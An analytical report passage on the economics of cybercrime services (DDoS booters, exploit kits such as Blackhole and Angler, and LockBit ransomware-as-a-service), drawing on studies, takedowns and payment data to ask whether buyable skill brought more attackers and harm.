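The number of attackers probably rose the most. The seizure of NightmareStresser in September 2026 gives an idea of the scale. Security experts said the booter had more than 550,000 users, according to Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. One person can hold several accounts, and opening an account is not an attack. Markovic (2026), in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services*, reports hundreds of thousands of attacks, which would be fewer than two per user. (Greig mentions only "hundreds" of attacks since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with so many users.)

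Attacks also increased, but how much is far less clear. In Collier and colleagues' model, the trend rises from roughly 30,000 attacks a week in mid-2016 to roughly 100,000 in late 2018. By late 2022 the same network of decoys recorded only about 45,000 a week, perhaps partly because booters had moved to methods that the decoys can't detect. The booters themselves claimed about 55 million a week at that time, more than 1,000 times as many. Such figures can help spot a sudden fall in attacks, but they can't establish the total.

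Serious harm seems to have risen much less than either. Most booter attacks interrupted a home connection for a few minutes, while a handful of botnets caused the worst damage. The attacks on Krebs, Dyn and Lonestar Cell came from three of the 33 groups of control servers. The $8.6 million order was against a man who helped write Mirai, so skilled people still carried out some of the most costly attacks. The attack on Dyn is the main counterexample.

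There is less evidence on heavy users. Titanium Stresser's operator personally launched 594 attacks on 181 targets, a large number for one person but only about 0.03% of the attacks the service was reportedly used for. Supply was far more concentrated. Some booters resell attacks that other booters carry out, and ten suppliers received 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded at the seized sites. A few services therefore made attacks possible for a very large number of occasional customers.

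In the first half of 2026, the security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations, but the attacks reached record strength (Woollacott, 2026, *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*). Woollacott gives the police some credit for the drop and attributes the greater strength to very large botnets and hijacked cloud servers. Organisations that have to withstand the largest attacks may be worse off, even though there are fewer attacks overall.

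## What did exploit kits change, and why did they decline?

Exploit kits attack the browsers of people who visit a web page. They gave customers control of strangers' computers, which was more valuable than a booter's ability to knock somebody offline for a few minutes. The kits date back to at least 2006, and by 2012 they were among the main ways criminals installed malware. In the spring of 2016, nearly all exploit kit traffic disappeared in less than three months.

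### Who did what

Attackers who infect computers through the web have to bring visitors to a malicious page, get past the browser's defences, and supply malware that makes money. Exploit kits allowed different people to do each job.

The kit's author wrote or bought exploits for browsers and their plug-ins (add-ons such as Flash and Java that ran videos and small programs inside web pages). Other people supplied the visitors, often by hacking legitimate sites or placing deceptive adverts. The customers, who no longer needed to understand browser flaws, brought the malware and made money by stealing bank passwords, selling fake antivirus software or selling access to the infected machines.

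Supplying visitors could be a business in itself. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of International Malvertising and Ransomware Schemes Extradited from Poland* describes charges against Maksim Silnikau and two other men, who allegedly posed as advertising companies from 2013 to 2022 under dozens of invented identities. If the charges are right, this work also took skill, though much of it lay in deceiving advertising firms.

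### How much malware came through kits

*Manufacturing Compromise*, a 2012 study by Grier, Ballard and colleagues, gives the best picture of the trade at its height. They combined 77,000 malicious web addresses from Google's list of dangerous sites with a list, compiled by volunteers, of addresses that led to kits. From these pages they collected more than 10,000 different programs that the pages tried to install. They ran each program in an isolated environment, grouped the programs by behaviour and had analysts identify each group's malware family.

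The programs came from at least 32 families, including many of the most prominent at the time, and a handful of exploit kits helped distribute them. Blackhole accounted for 29% of the malicious addresses. The researchers tied 11 of the 17 most popular families to specific kits, and Blackhole distributed nine of those 11. By contrast, the malicious email attachments the researchers collected contained only six families, mostly worms that were almost nine years old.

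Kits may have been even more important than these figures suggest. About 47% of the sites that sent visitors into an attack led to a recognisable kit. Another 49% led straight to a program file, and in those cases the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit had been involved.

Renting a kit also saved customers a lot of upkeep. The attack pages stayed online for a median of 2.5 hours, so somebody had to keep moving them to new addresses. Blackhole's author did this for customers who rented a server, and also updated the exploits.

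### What customers paid and what they got

Grier and colleagues report that renting a Blackhole server cost from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. They couldn't explain why the range was so narrow. Krebs on Security reported in 2013 that customers could also buy a licence to run the software themselves, at $700 for three months or $1,500 for a year. A more exclusive kit by the same author cost $10,000 a month.

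Blackhole reportedly infected 9–14% of the computers that reached it. That figure comes from screenshots of the kit's control panel, which is weak evidence, and Grier and colleagues call it anecdotal. Nobody sampled the campaigns, and people may have been more likely to publish screenshots of successful ones. The rate would also have varied with the visitors, since a kit can do little to a computer whose software is up to date.

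Even at a much lower success rate, infections would still have been cheap. One service paid its suppliers between $0.80 and $3 per thousand visits. A customer who bought 100,000 visits at $3 per thousand and rented Blackhole for a month would have spent $800. At a 9% success rate, this would have infected 9,000 computers for about nine cents each. At 1%, each infection would have cost 80 cents. The customer would probably have paid more for visits than the service paid its suppliers, but each infection would still have cost far less than an hour of labour.

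The security company Group-IB estimated that Blackhole had more than 1,000 customers and earned its author $50,000 a month (Krebs on Security, 2016). That is about $50 per customer per month, a tenth of the rent for a hosted kit, so many of the 1,000 were probably not paying at the time. Most customers used the kit to spread malware that stole from bank accounts. They seem to have been much more businesslike than the gamers who rented booters.

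The kit spared these customers most of the up-front work of developing an exploit, which the work-averse attacker tries to put off. The kit's author did that work once for everyone who rented it.

### Inside a Russian exploit market

Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, studied the supply side by joining a Russian criminal forum. Building a credible identity took about six months. In the forum's records for 2010 to 2017, 22 sellers offered 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities in 38 packages.

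Only six of the packages were exploit kits, with a median price of $400 for a rental of two to three weeks. Kit prices fell over the period. Packages of standalone exploits, which buyers had to deploy themselves, cost almost $3,000 on average and up to $8,000. The price trend is uncertain with so few kits, but it fits the idea that renting an attack was becoming a cheap consumer service while expert tools remained expensive.

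New exploits for a given software maker's products typically appeared about six months apart. Exploits that first reached the market in kits did so a median of 294 days after the flaw was published, compared with 75 days for standalone exploits. Kit customers were therefore mostly attacking people who hadn't updated their software for many months. However, sellers were getting faster, and the age of newly offered exploits fell by roughly 30% a year.

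Allodi also compared the market with Symantec's records of mass attacks. Exploits from packages that cost twice as much had about half the odds of turning up in mass attacks. This is what one would expect if cheaper tools lead to more attacks, but it doesn't prove that price was the cause, since somebody who pays $8,000 for an exploit may use it sparingly to avoid notice.

The study covers one forum and leaves out exploits whose sellers didn't identify the flaw by its public reference number. But sellers offered Blackhole and other leading kits there, so the forum was probably an important part of the trade.

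### The end of Blackhole and Angler

In October 2013, Russian police arrested Blackhole's author, Dmitry Fedotov, and his team. A Moscow court later sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony. Experts interviewed for *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators* (Lemos, 2013) expected the arrests to have little effect on the criminal underground.

They were right to expect a replacement. A kit called Angler became available for rent in late 2013 and was soon more sophisticated than Blackhole had been. According to *Angler by Lurk* (2016), by Kaspersky, a security company that helped to investigate the case, a Russian gang called Lurk had built the kit to steal from Russian banks and businesses. Kaspersky suggests that Lurk began renting it out partly because better security in banking software had made theft less profitable. If so, a defence against one crime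 encouraged skilled criminals to rent their tool to other criminals.

Angler accounted for about two thirds of all exploit kit traffic in early 2016, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit Kit Activity Down 96% Since April* (2016). The Record reported that Britain's National Crime Agency put Angler's turnover at about $34 million a year.

On 1 June 2016, The Moscow Times' *Fifty Russian Hackers Arrested for Stealing $25.5M* (2016) reported raids on a hacker group in 15 Russian regions. The group was Lurk. Angler disappeared on 7 June. The Russian authorities did not mention Angler at the time, and months later some experts still doubted that its disappearance was connected to the raids. But Biasini, a researcher at the networking company Cisco, found that a single account linked to Angler had registered about 85% of the known web addresses used to control Lurk's malware. In February 2017, Russian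 officials accused the Lurk group of having developed Angler, according to Dissent's *Russia Arrests Nine More Involved with the Lurk Malware* (2017).

Exploit kit traffic fell 96% between the beginning of April and mid-June 2016, the security company Proofpoint reported in *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016). Many customers of the Angler kit had moved to a rival, Neutrino, which soon raised its price from $3,500 to $7,000 a month, according to The Register's *Demise of Angler, the world's worst exploit kit, still shrouded in mystery*.

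This time, no successor restored the market. Neutrino also went out of use later in 2016, and the next leading kit, RIG, declined steeply from April 2017. By early 2018, the long-running kit Magnitude attacked only people in South Korea and relied entirely on Internet Explorer, according to Malwarebytes' *Exploit kits* (2018).

### Arrests, updates or the end of plug-ins?

The arrests can't account for the whole decline, though they are the obvious explanation for Angler's sudden end. Proofpoint saw Angler's traffic fall sharply from mid-May, at least two weeks before the raids were announced. Another large kit, Nuclear, had already faded that spring, around the time security researchers published details of its operation.

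Angler wasn't big enough to explain a 96% fall, either. If it had two thirds of the traffic in early April, its disappearance would have left 33% of the original total. Only 4% remained, so the other kits' combined traffic must have fallen by at least 88%, even though they had taken on many of Angler's customers.

Neutrino's price rise suggests that the problem at first was a shortage of good kits, because a seller can hardly double the price of something customers no longer want. High prices should have attracted new sellers, as the gap left by Blackhole had in 2013. But the sellers who appeared had little to offer, and by 2017 kits were cheap again but didn't work well. That year a kit called Disdain rented for $1,400 a month, CyberScoop reported, and customers considered it poor quality.

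Faster updates are one likely reason exploit kits declined. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers received a patch every six months, about a third would still be open to attack after 294 days, the median age of the exploits that Allodi found in kits. If half received it every two weeks, fewer than one in a million would be. These rates are invented, and some computers never update, but they show how automatic updates can make a business that depends on old flaws unprofitable.

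A kit could get around this by using zero-days, which have no patch yet, but these were scarce and expensive. Proofpoint's *Where are the exploits of yesteryear?* attributes the decline more to the faster ageing of vulnerabilities than to the loss of individual kits. It mentions quicker patches, fewer zero-days and the move away from plug-ins.

The evidence on plug-ins is strongest for Java. Allodi found that new Java exploits became much rarer after 2013. Browsers began to block the plug-in that year, and an update tightened its default security settings in January, nine months before Fedotov's arrest. Attackers exploited Flash for longer. It accounted for eight of the ten most exploited vulnerabilities in 2015, six in 2016 and three in 2017, according to the security company Recorded Future, which attributes the fall mainly to declining use of Flash. By then, about 60% of users had switched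 to Google's Chrome browser, which blocked Flash by default.

Chrome itself was also hard to attack. Kits worked mainly against Microsoft's browsers, and by May 2017 Internet Explorer 11 and Edge together had only 19% of the desktop market, according to figures cited by the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These changes were too gradual to explain a collapse within a few weeks. The arrests probably determined when Angler disappeared, and software changes probably prevented anyone from replacing it. Booters often came back after police seizures, and the machines they misused were as insecure as before, but exploit kits had lost many of the targets that made them worth renting.

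It is hard to tell how much updates contributed to the decline and how much the end of plug-ins did, because the same browsers introduced both at about the same time. Users who moved to Chrome got faster patches and no longer ran Flash by default. Most of them became safer without learning anything about security.

### Did the harm fall, or did it move?

Some harm seems to have stopped for a while. Proofpoint noted that two major groups appeared to have suspended their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino. A Malwarebytes analyst told The Register that malware campaigns had slowed, which he found puzzling.

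But criminals could also reach victims by email. Necurs, a botnet that had been sending hundreds of millions of malicious emails a day, went silent at about the same time as Angler. Biasini reported that it was back after about three weeks, spreading the same ransomware and banking malware as before. Email attacks can work by persuading the recipient to open an attachment, so they don't necessarily need a browser flaw. In Grier and colleagues' data from 2012, email attachments had carried little except old worms, but by 2016 email was a leading way to distribute new malware.

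In June 2016, when customers were moving from Angler to Neutrino, a researcher known as Kafeine told SecurityWeek that most of the routes criminals used to reach victims were still open, and that the criminals had merely "switched weapons". Because they were switching between kits at the time, the comment is weak evidence about whether those who later gave up on kits turned to email. Recorded Future found that both kits and phishing campaigns moved from Flash to Microsoft products, which is compatible with a shift to email but doesn't measure one.

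Figures for kit traffic cover attempts through only one route, and none of these sources totals the victims or the money lost across all routes, so whether total harm fell is uncertain. Browsing the web did become safer and stayed safer, since kits never regained their former importance. But criminals who could use email instead may have lost little.

### Many customers, few suppliers

Kits let many people attack without knowing how, but only while somebody else maintained the tool, and few people could fill that role. Allodi argues that customers had to trust a seller a great deal before agreeing to a long rental, and that only well-established sellers had earned that trust. After a prominent member was arrested in 2013, the Russian forum also expelled inactive members and began to admit only people it could vouch for or who had a reputation among hackers. Customers needed less skill at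 writing exploits than before kits, but a newcomer could still have trouble finding a trustworthy seller.

The suppliers themselves depended on scarce experts. A broker nicknamed "J.P. Morgan", who worked with Blackhole's author, Fedotov, announced a budget of $100,000 to buy zero-days and later raised it to $200,000. After Fedotov's arrest, the broker offered $450,000 for browser and plug-in vulnerabilities to use in a new kit, according to Krebs on Security.

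US prosecutors say that Silnikau, the man accused of running the fake advertising companies, also used the name J.P. Morgan. He is believed to have developed Angler, according to The Record's August 2026 report, *Belarusian cybercriminal behind Ransom Cartel gets 16-year prison sentence*. The sentence was for a later ransomware operation, and Security Affairs reported that the separate Angler case was still unresolved that month. The shared nickname doesn't prove that Silnikau was the broker, and Kaspersky credits Angler to Lurk. Both accounts could be partly true, since the US charges concern the kit's distribution and Lurk may have written it. Either way, a small number of people seem to have supplied tools to a large part of the criminal world.

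This concentration made the trade vulnerable in two ways. Police could remove a supplier, but its customers could move to a rival. The criminals behind one major ransomware family had started using Neutrino by 11 May 2016, weeks before Angler vanished. Browser makers could also remove the weaknesses that all the kits relied on, which left customers with no better supplier.

Neither weakness depends on how skilled the customers are, but the first depends on customers having to rent the kit. Angler's customers lost their tool when its operators stopped running it, whereas anyone who had downloaded Mirai's code could keep using it after its authors were arrested. AI models differ in the same way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer who misuses it, but anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run them unsupervised, and the developer can't take those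 copies back.

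## Did ransomware-as-a-service bring more attackers and more harm?

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, and the attacker demands payment for the key that restores them. Under ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and give the developers a share of any ransom. An exploit kit's customers had to find their own way to make money from the computers they infected, whereas ransomware services also help affiliates collect the ransom. They typically provide one website for negotiating with victims and another, called a leak site, for publishing data stolen from those who refuse to pay.

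### Who does what, and who gets the money

Some affiliates break into the victim's network themselves, and others buy access from an initial access broker, a hacker who has already broken in. Affiliates usually steal data before encrypting it, so that they can threaten to publish it even if the victim can restore everything from backups. Many victims hire a negotiator, a company that bargains with the affiliate and buys the cryptocurrency if the victim decides to pay.

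*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) traced ransom payments and studied how developers and affiliates split them. Affiliates normally keep most of the money. The developers of LockBit, one of the largest services, took 20%. At Conti, another large gang, the developers' share ranged from 5% to 40% but was mostly 20%. Affiliates also tended to keep a higher percentage of larger ransoms, which suggests that developers were competing for affiliates who could extort rich victims.

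The average price of access to a network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures from the security firm Darkweb IQ in Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall to automation and a glut of stolen passwords. But much of the cheap access is of limited use, and brokers still charge far more for full control of a large company's network.

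### LockBit's 194 affiliates

LockBit accounted for about 25% of ransomware attacks in 2023–2024, according to *Operation Cronos*, from Britain's National Crime Agency. In February 2024 the agency and its foreign partners took over LockBit's systems and obtained records of its affiliates. The counts below come from the agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, published in May 2024, except the last, which is calculated by subtraction.

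| Affiliates who... | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| used LockBit's services | 194 | 100% |
| built an attack | 148 | 76% |
| negotiated with a victim | 119 | 61% |
| apparently received a ransom | 80 | 41% |

An affiliate who builds an attack with LockBit's tools has only prepared it and may never use it. Negotiation is firmer evidence that an attack took place, because it starts only after a victim has been hit. Of the 194 affiliates, 75 never negotiated, and another 39 negotiated but seem never to have received a ransom. So up to 114 people paid thousands to join and earned nothing.

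Some of the 114 still did damage. The 39 who negotiated had each attacked somebody. Another 29 built attacks but never negotiated, and any victims they had may have restored their files from backups or not replied. Counting only the affiliates who made money would leave out all 68.

The number of attackers is a poor measure of harm, because some affiliates were much more active than others. Between June 2022 and February 2024, affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks, and at least 2,110 victims negotiated to some extent. That averages about 47 attacks for each affiliate who built any, and about 18 negotiations for each who negotiated. One affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, then built 127 more attacks, negotiated with 50 victims and received several ransoms. Another 46 affiliates never built an attack, so stopping all of them would have helped victims less than stopping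 that one person.

Even the figure of 194 is only an approximate count of people. In *Unveiling the Fallout*, the security company Trend Micro thought that several of the listed accounts existed only for testing. But it also suspected one affiliate of leading a subgroup, so some accounts may have represented teams.

The 114 didn't necessarily fail for lack of skill, either. Twenty affiliates joined in December 2023, two months before the takeover, so they had little time to earn anything. LockBit was then trying to recruit affiliates from ALPHV, a rival service that the police had just disrupted, so some of these newcomers were probably experienced criminals. Other account names matched aliases that members of Conti had used. LockBit clearly attracted people who already knew how to attack, but its records don't show how many of the others would have stayed out of crime without it.

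A later leak gives a better view of the beginners. In May 2025 somebody hacked LockBit and published a database from its management system, which *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) analysed. By then LockBit was offering a cheap membership tier for $777. The database labelled 62 of its 75 users "newbie", although this may have meant only that they were new to LockBit.

The database contains 208 negotiation chats from a little over four months, or about 47 a month. In many of them, the victim never wrote anything. Before the takeover, LockBit's affiliates had negotiated with about 105 victims a month. LockBit regained plenty of affiliates by admitting newcomers cheaply, but negotiations didn't return to their earlier volume.

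### More attackers or bigger ransoms?

Ransom payments grew greatly while ransomware services were spreading. Cable and colleagues cite a study that traced $12.8 million in payments to 15 older kinds of ransomware between 2013 and 2017. The study missed much of the total, since other researchers traced more than $40 million each to two well-known kinds, CryptoLocker and CryptoWall. But Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated payments of $220 million in 2019 alone, $983 million in 2021 and $1.1 billion in 2023.

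Some of this growth came from changes in how gangs operated, not from new attackers. During the same period, gangs began stealing data as well as encrypting it, and they moved from individual computers to large organisations, setting each demand according to the victim's revenue. The average payment rose steadily from 2019 to 2022. The same number of criminals could have collected much more money by choosing richer victims.

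The service model probably did contribute, because each attack on a large organisation takes separate effort. A small team of developers could not have run 2,110 negotiations in 20 months while also maintaining the software. Affiliates supplied the labour, which would let a gang attack more victims even if every affiliate were already a capable hacker.

### What happened when the software leaked

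Leaks have let people use ransomware without joining a service or sharing the proceeds. Code or builders from several major gangs, including Babuk, LockBit and Conti, became public in 2021 and 2022. A builder is a program with menus that produces a customised copy of the ransomware, so the user doesn't need to know how to program. According to Cisco's security research group, Talos, Babuk's code seems to have leaked by mistake, while affiliates published LockBit's builder in protest at the gang's policies.

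The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* quotes Allan Liska, an analyst at Recorded Future, who said his team had found more than 150 "new" groups in 2022, most of them using code stolen from the Conti or REvil gangs. In the first four months of 2023, the company identified 88 "new" variants, most of which were also recycled code. One person can produce several variants, so these numbers don't measure how many people became attackers.

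Most of the newcomers that Cisco Talos describes demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while the well-known gangs typically demanded millions. An attacker would need 228 victims to pay $4,390 each to make $1 million. Cisco Talos suggests that these newcomers were people working alone, beginners, or attackers cautiously testing their software. Some targeted individuals and small companies that could never have paid millions. The figures are demands, so we don't know how much anybody paid.

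Some users of leaked code were more ambitious. RA Group adapted Babuk's code and used it to extort manufacturers, insurers and drug companies in several countries. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten ransomware families built on Babuk's code that attack ESXi, a product companies use to run many virtual servers on one machine. SentinelLABS argues that the leak helped people who couldn't have written such a program themselves. But experienced gangs used the code too. SentinelLABS also found similarities to Babuk in software used by Conti, one of the most successful gangs, which had been struggling to get its own version to work. A lack of skill had evidently been holding back Conti as well as the amateurs.

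Mirai's code found and took over insecure devices by itself. Copied ransomware only locks the files, so its user still has to get into the network of a victim who can afford to pay.

### Record claims and falling payments

Chainalysis reported that gangs claimed 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024, while payments fell by about 8% to $820 million. About 28% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556. If these figures are right, criminals attacked more organisations and earned slightly less, though each figure should be treated with some caution.

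The 8% fall may disappear, because Chainalysis adds to its totals for years as it identifies more payments. It initially put the 2020 total at $350 million and later at more than $900 million, and it raised its estimate for 2022 by 24%, as ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and the revised one is $892 million. The 8% fall is the difference between the first estimate for 2025 and the revised estimate for 2024. If we compare the first estimates for both years instead, payments rose by about 1%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach or exceed $900 million, which would cancel out the fall.

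The number of claimed victims is even less reliable, because it comes from the gangs' own leak sites. Gangs want to look successful, and the security company Arete told Chainalysis that several had reposted old victims or copied them from other gangs' sites. The firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks in the third quarter of 2026, but victims had confirmed only 247 of them (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). An unconfirmed attack may still be real, since many victims would rather keep quiet. Leak sites also miss some real attacks, because a victim who pays promptly may never appear on one.

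False claims could also distort the payment rate, if Chainalysis counts them among the victims who didn't pay. The rate fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and then to 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The last drop looks suspiciously sudden, but Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) supports the finding that most victims now refuse to pay. Nearly 80% of the ransomware cases that Coveware helped companies respond to in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment, and that figure doesn't depend on what gangs claim.

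The median payment in Coveware's data that quarter was $400,000, nearly seven times Chainalysis's median for 2025. The two samples differ, because Chainalysis includes any payment it can trace, however small, while Coveware sees organisations that hire professional help.

The latest counts show more claimed victims and more gangs. The security company Check Point found 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most in any quarter so far, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. They came from 117 groups, 42 of which had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter to 58% in the second and 49% in the third, according to Davison (2026), in *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*. (Coker mentions AI as a possible explanation for the surge.)

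More groups don't necessarily mean more attackers. Affiliates move between services, and a new name may belong to people who have been attacking companies for years. Groups can also vary widely in size. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* reports that leaked chats showed a core of about nine people at The Gentlemen, one of the three largest services, working with a wider network of affiliates. Some operators do seem to be young newcomers. Spanish and German authorities dismantled a group called KillSec in 2026 and arrested three people, including a suspected operator who was 16.

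### The harm that ransoms leave out

An attack can cost a victim far more than the ransom, whether or not the victim pays it. The casino company MGM refused to pay after an attack in 2023 and estimated its losses at more than $100 million. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of economic damage, three times the total payments to ransomware criminals that Chainalysis has traced for that year.

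Recovery also probably cost LockBit's victims much more than ransoms did. US victims paid about $91 million in ransoms across roughly 1,700 attacks from January 2020 to May 2023, or about $53,000 per attack, according to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). The National Crime Agency puts LockBit's worldwide cost, including recovery, in the billions, though its figure covers a wider area and a different period.

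When ransomware hits hospitals, much of the harm falls on patients and isn't counted in ransom totals. WannaCry, for example, led English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. Ransomware services didn't cause that attack, which needed no affiliates, but they have since brought many more attackers into healthcare. LockBit's affiliates targeted more than 100 hospitals and healthcare companies.

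After the attack on the children's hospital in December 2022, LockBit's administrator apologised, gave away the decryption key and said the affiliate responsible had been expelled for breaking the rules. The seized records showed that the affiliate had never left. Because the key was free, the attack would not show up in a count of LockBit's income. The National Crime Agency also found numerous cases in which victims paid for a key that did not work, and LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after a victim had paid.

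### Where LockBit's affiliates went

In February 2024 the police shut down LockBit's servers and used its leak site to publish details of the operation. Affiliates who logged in found a personal message that the authorities might contact them. In May the police named LockBit's administrator as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian who had offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him.

Within about three months, the number of active affiliates had fallen to 69, and monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%. The National Crime Agency led the takedown and had an interest in its success, but other evidence also points to a decline. Trend Micro examined 95 victims that LockBit listed after the takedown and found that over two thirds had been attacked before it. In one negotiation, an affiliate demanded just $2,800. LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80%, according to Chainalysis data cited by Castaño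 and colleagues.

Ransomware as a whole recovered much better than LockBit did. Check Point's *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2025* reports that the number of claimed victims held steady at 520 to 540 a month despite numerous takedowns, because police mainly hit the core groups while affiliates quickly join another service or start their own. When Angler disappeared, its customers lost their means of getting into computers. LockBit's affiliates lost their software and a brand that victims recognised, but those who knew how to break into a network still could, and other developers were eager to recruit them.

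It is unclear how many of them took up such offers. The best-documented case is that of a criminal known as Hastalamuerte, who had worked with LockBit and two other services before joining a fourth, Qilin. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) says Hastalamuerte left Qilin after a dispute over an unpaid commission of about $48,000 and founded The Gentlemen.

LockBit relaunched in September 2025 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of only about $500. It claimed 163 victims in the first quarter of 2026, which ranked it fourth, but the number fell in each of the next two quarters. Pogorelec reports that researchers suggest former affiliates had found new partners and chose not to return. By the third quarter LockBit was no longer among the ten largest groups, while The Gentlemen, with 339 claimed victims, ranked second behind Qilin.

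## What held attackers back once skill could be bought?

More than half of LockBit's affiliates seem never to have received a ransom, even though they had professional software. A criminal who buys an attack tool still has to find victims, collect their money and keep it. The people who sell the tools have to maintain servers and keep customers happy.

*Silicon den* compares these problems with those of a technology start-up. Unlike other founders, criminals can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for growth out of profits. On the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues liken this to running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

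### Six stages of a criminal business

The *Silicon den* model divides the growth of a cybercrime into six stages, which Hughes and colleagues summarise roughly as follows:

1. **Preconditions:** the circumstances that make the crime possible.
2. **Barriers to entry:** what a newcomer must have before starting, such as skill or equipment.
3. **Routes to scale:** ways of growing beyond the first experiments, which rival criminals compete to find.
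4. **Bottlenecks:** whatever slows that growth.
5. **Weak defenders:** companies and police who are absent or unable to respond effectively.
6. **Saturation:** the limits to growth, including competition for the same resources.

In the model, skill is mainly a barrier to entry, so a criminal who can buy it may still get stuck at a later stage. Booters, websites that sell flooding attacks, illustrate all six stages.

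The preconditions were partly social. According to *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, flooding attacks first became well known as a form of protest, in which many people directed their own computers at one target. Splinter groups then used them for harassment and amusement. The idea caught on in online gaming, where a minority of players already enjoyed cheating and tormenting others. The internet also had plenty of badly configured machines to misuse.

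To enter the business, an operator needed a website, a way to take payments and a source of attack traffic. One operator told the researchers that creating a booter was easy and that providing the power was "the tricky part". Newcomers could resell attacks from larger booters instead, and another operator said that 70% of his power came from other sites.

Booters grew by selling to people with no technical skill, but growth created bottlenecks. The largest services ran dozens of servers, and few competent people were willing to maintain them. If a booter attracted more customers than its staff could handle, it went offline and the customers left for a rival.

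Defenders were weak partly because each attack was minor. Customers believed, usually correctly, that the police would not bother with them, and operators tended to believe that their customers carried all the legal responsibility, which was usually wrong. Police takedowns eventually hurt the trade, but only temporarily. Competition also limited the market, because booters wanted the same gamers as customers and drew on the same pool of insecure machines.

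### The tedious work behind the service

Collier and colleagues wanted to learn what kinds of work people did to run and maintain booters. They conducted eleven interviews with people who did this work, recruited through the booters' websites and chat channels, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat communities. They found that these people spent most of their time on dull maintenance.

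Booter staff configured servers, dealt with complaints and moved to a new hosting company whenever the old one banned them. Forum moderators read hundreds of posts to remove spam and abuse, often unpaid or for about $20 a month. This work brought little respect from other hackers, who admire technical skill and notice maintenance only when it fails.

Many people gave up. One booter provider said he had "lost all motivation" after almost a year. Someone else wrote in a chat channel, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it". He had enough skill and equipment, and the police had not stopped him.

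The history of Zeus, a program that stole bank logins, shows that attackers still had work to do once the software was free. Zeus went on sale in 2007 for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, nobody could charge much for the program itself, but customers still struggled to set it up. People with moderate skills began charging a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for them.

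The interviews are good evidence that the work is boring, but weaker evidence that boredom limits the amount of crime. The people who agreed to talk may have been unusually disillusioned, and all of them came from one kind of business. When somebody quits, a replacement may be waiting. Boredom can also push talented people towards worse crimes. Marcus Hutchins, whose story the study takes from a profile in *Wired*, grew tired of his botnets and the "whiny customers" of his hosting service, so he gave up both and concentrated on writing malware. (He later moved into legitimate security work.)

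### Partners and payments

Dividing up the work also requires criminals to deal with strangers who may cheat them and whom they can't take to court. Lusthaus (2025), in *The Cybercrime Industry*, calls it a paradox that such a large, specialised industry grew amid so much distrust. Forums are part of the explanation because they let buyers check a seller's reputation, and some offer escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received the goods. But people have to run these systems, and forums without active moderators tend to fill with spam or break down over disputes.

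Even with moderators, fraud is common. One booter customer complained in a chat channel that a supplier took more than a week to deliver half of the promised server capacity, let it fail, and then blocked him when he asked for a refund.

Collecting money means dealing with companies that don't want criminals as customers. A booter provider described having to spread income across many accounts because the payment company restricted any account that received a lot. The provider had to collect payments as well as run attacks, and the payment company could interfere with collection without knowing anything about flooding attacks.

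A change in payment systems can let a crime grow even if attackers become no more skilled. Ransomware gangs were already collecting ransoms through prepaid cards by 2012, according to *Plus Ça Change*, a talk on cybercrime trends (Clayton, 2019). Cryptocurrency later made it practical to demand millions, which would have been awkward to collect in prepaid cards.

### Did losses grow as fast as the supply of tools?

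In 2011 a report for the British government put the cost of cybercrime to the country at £27 billion a year, and many experts didn't believe it. The Ministry of Defence asked for a more careful estimate. The result was a 2012 study by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, which separates what criminals earn from what society loses:

cost to society = direct losses + indirect losses + defence costs

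Direct losses fall on the victims. Indirect losses are spread more widely and include the business that banks lose when people are afraid to use online banking. Defence costs include antivirus software and police work. The criminals' income can be a tiny fraction of the total. The botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam.

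Some of the researchers repeated the exercise with new colleagues seven years later. Anderson, Barton and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found much the same overall picture:

| Kind of crime | Typical cost per person per year |
|---|---|
| Tax and welfare fraud, now often committed online | Hundreds of dollars |
| Payment fraud and similar crimes that computers have transformed | Tens of dollars |
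| New crimes that depend on computers | Tens of cents |

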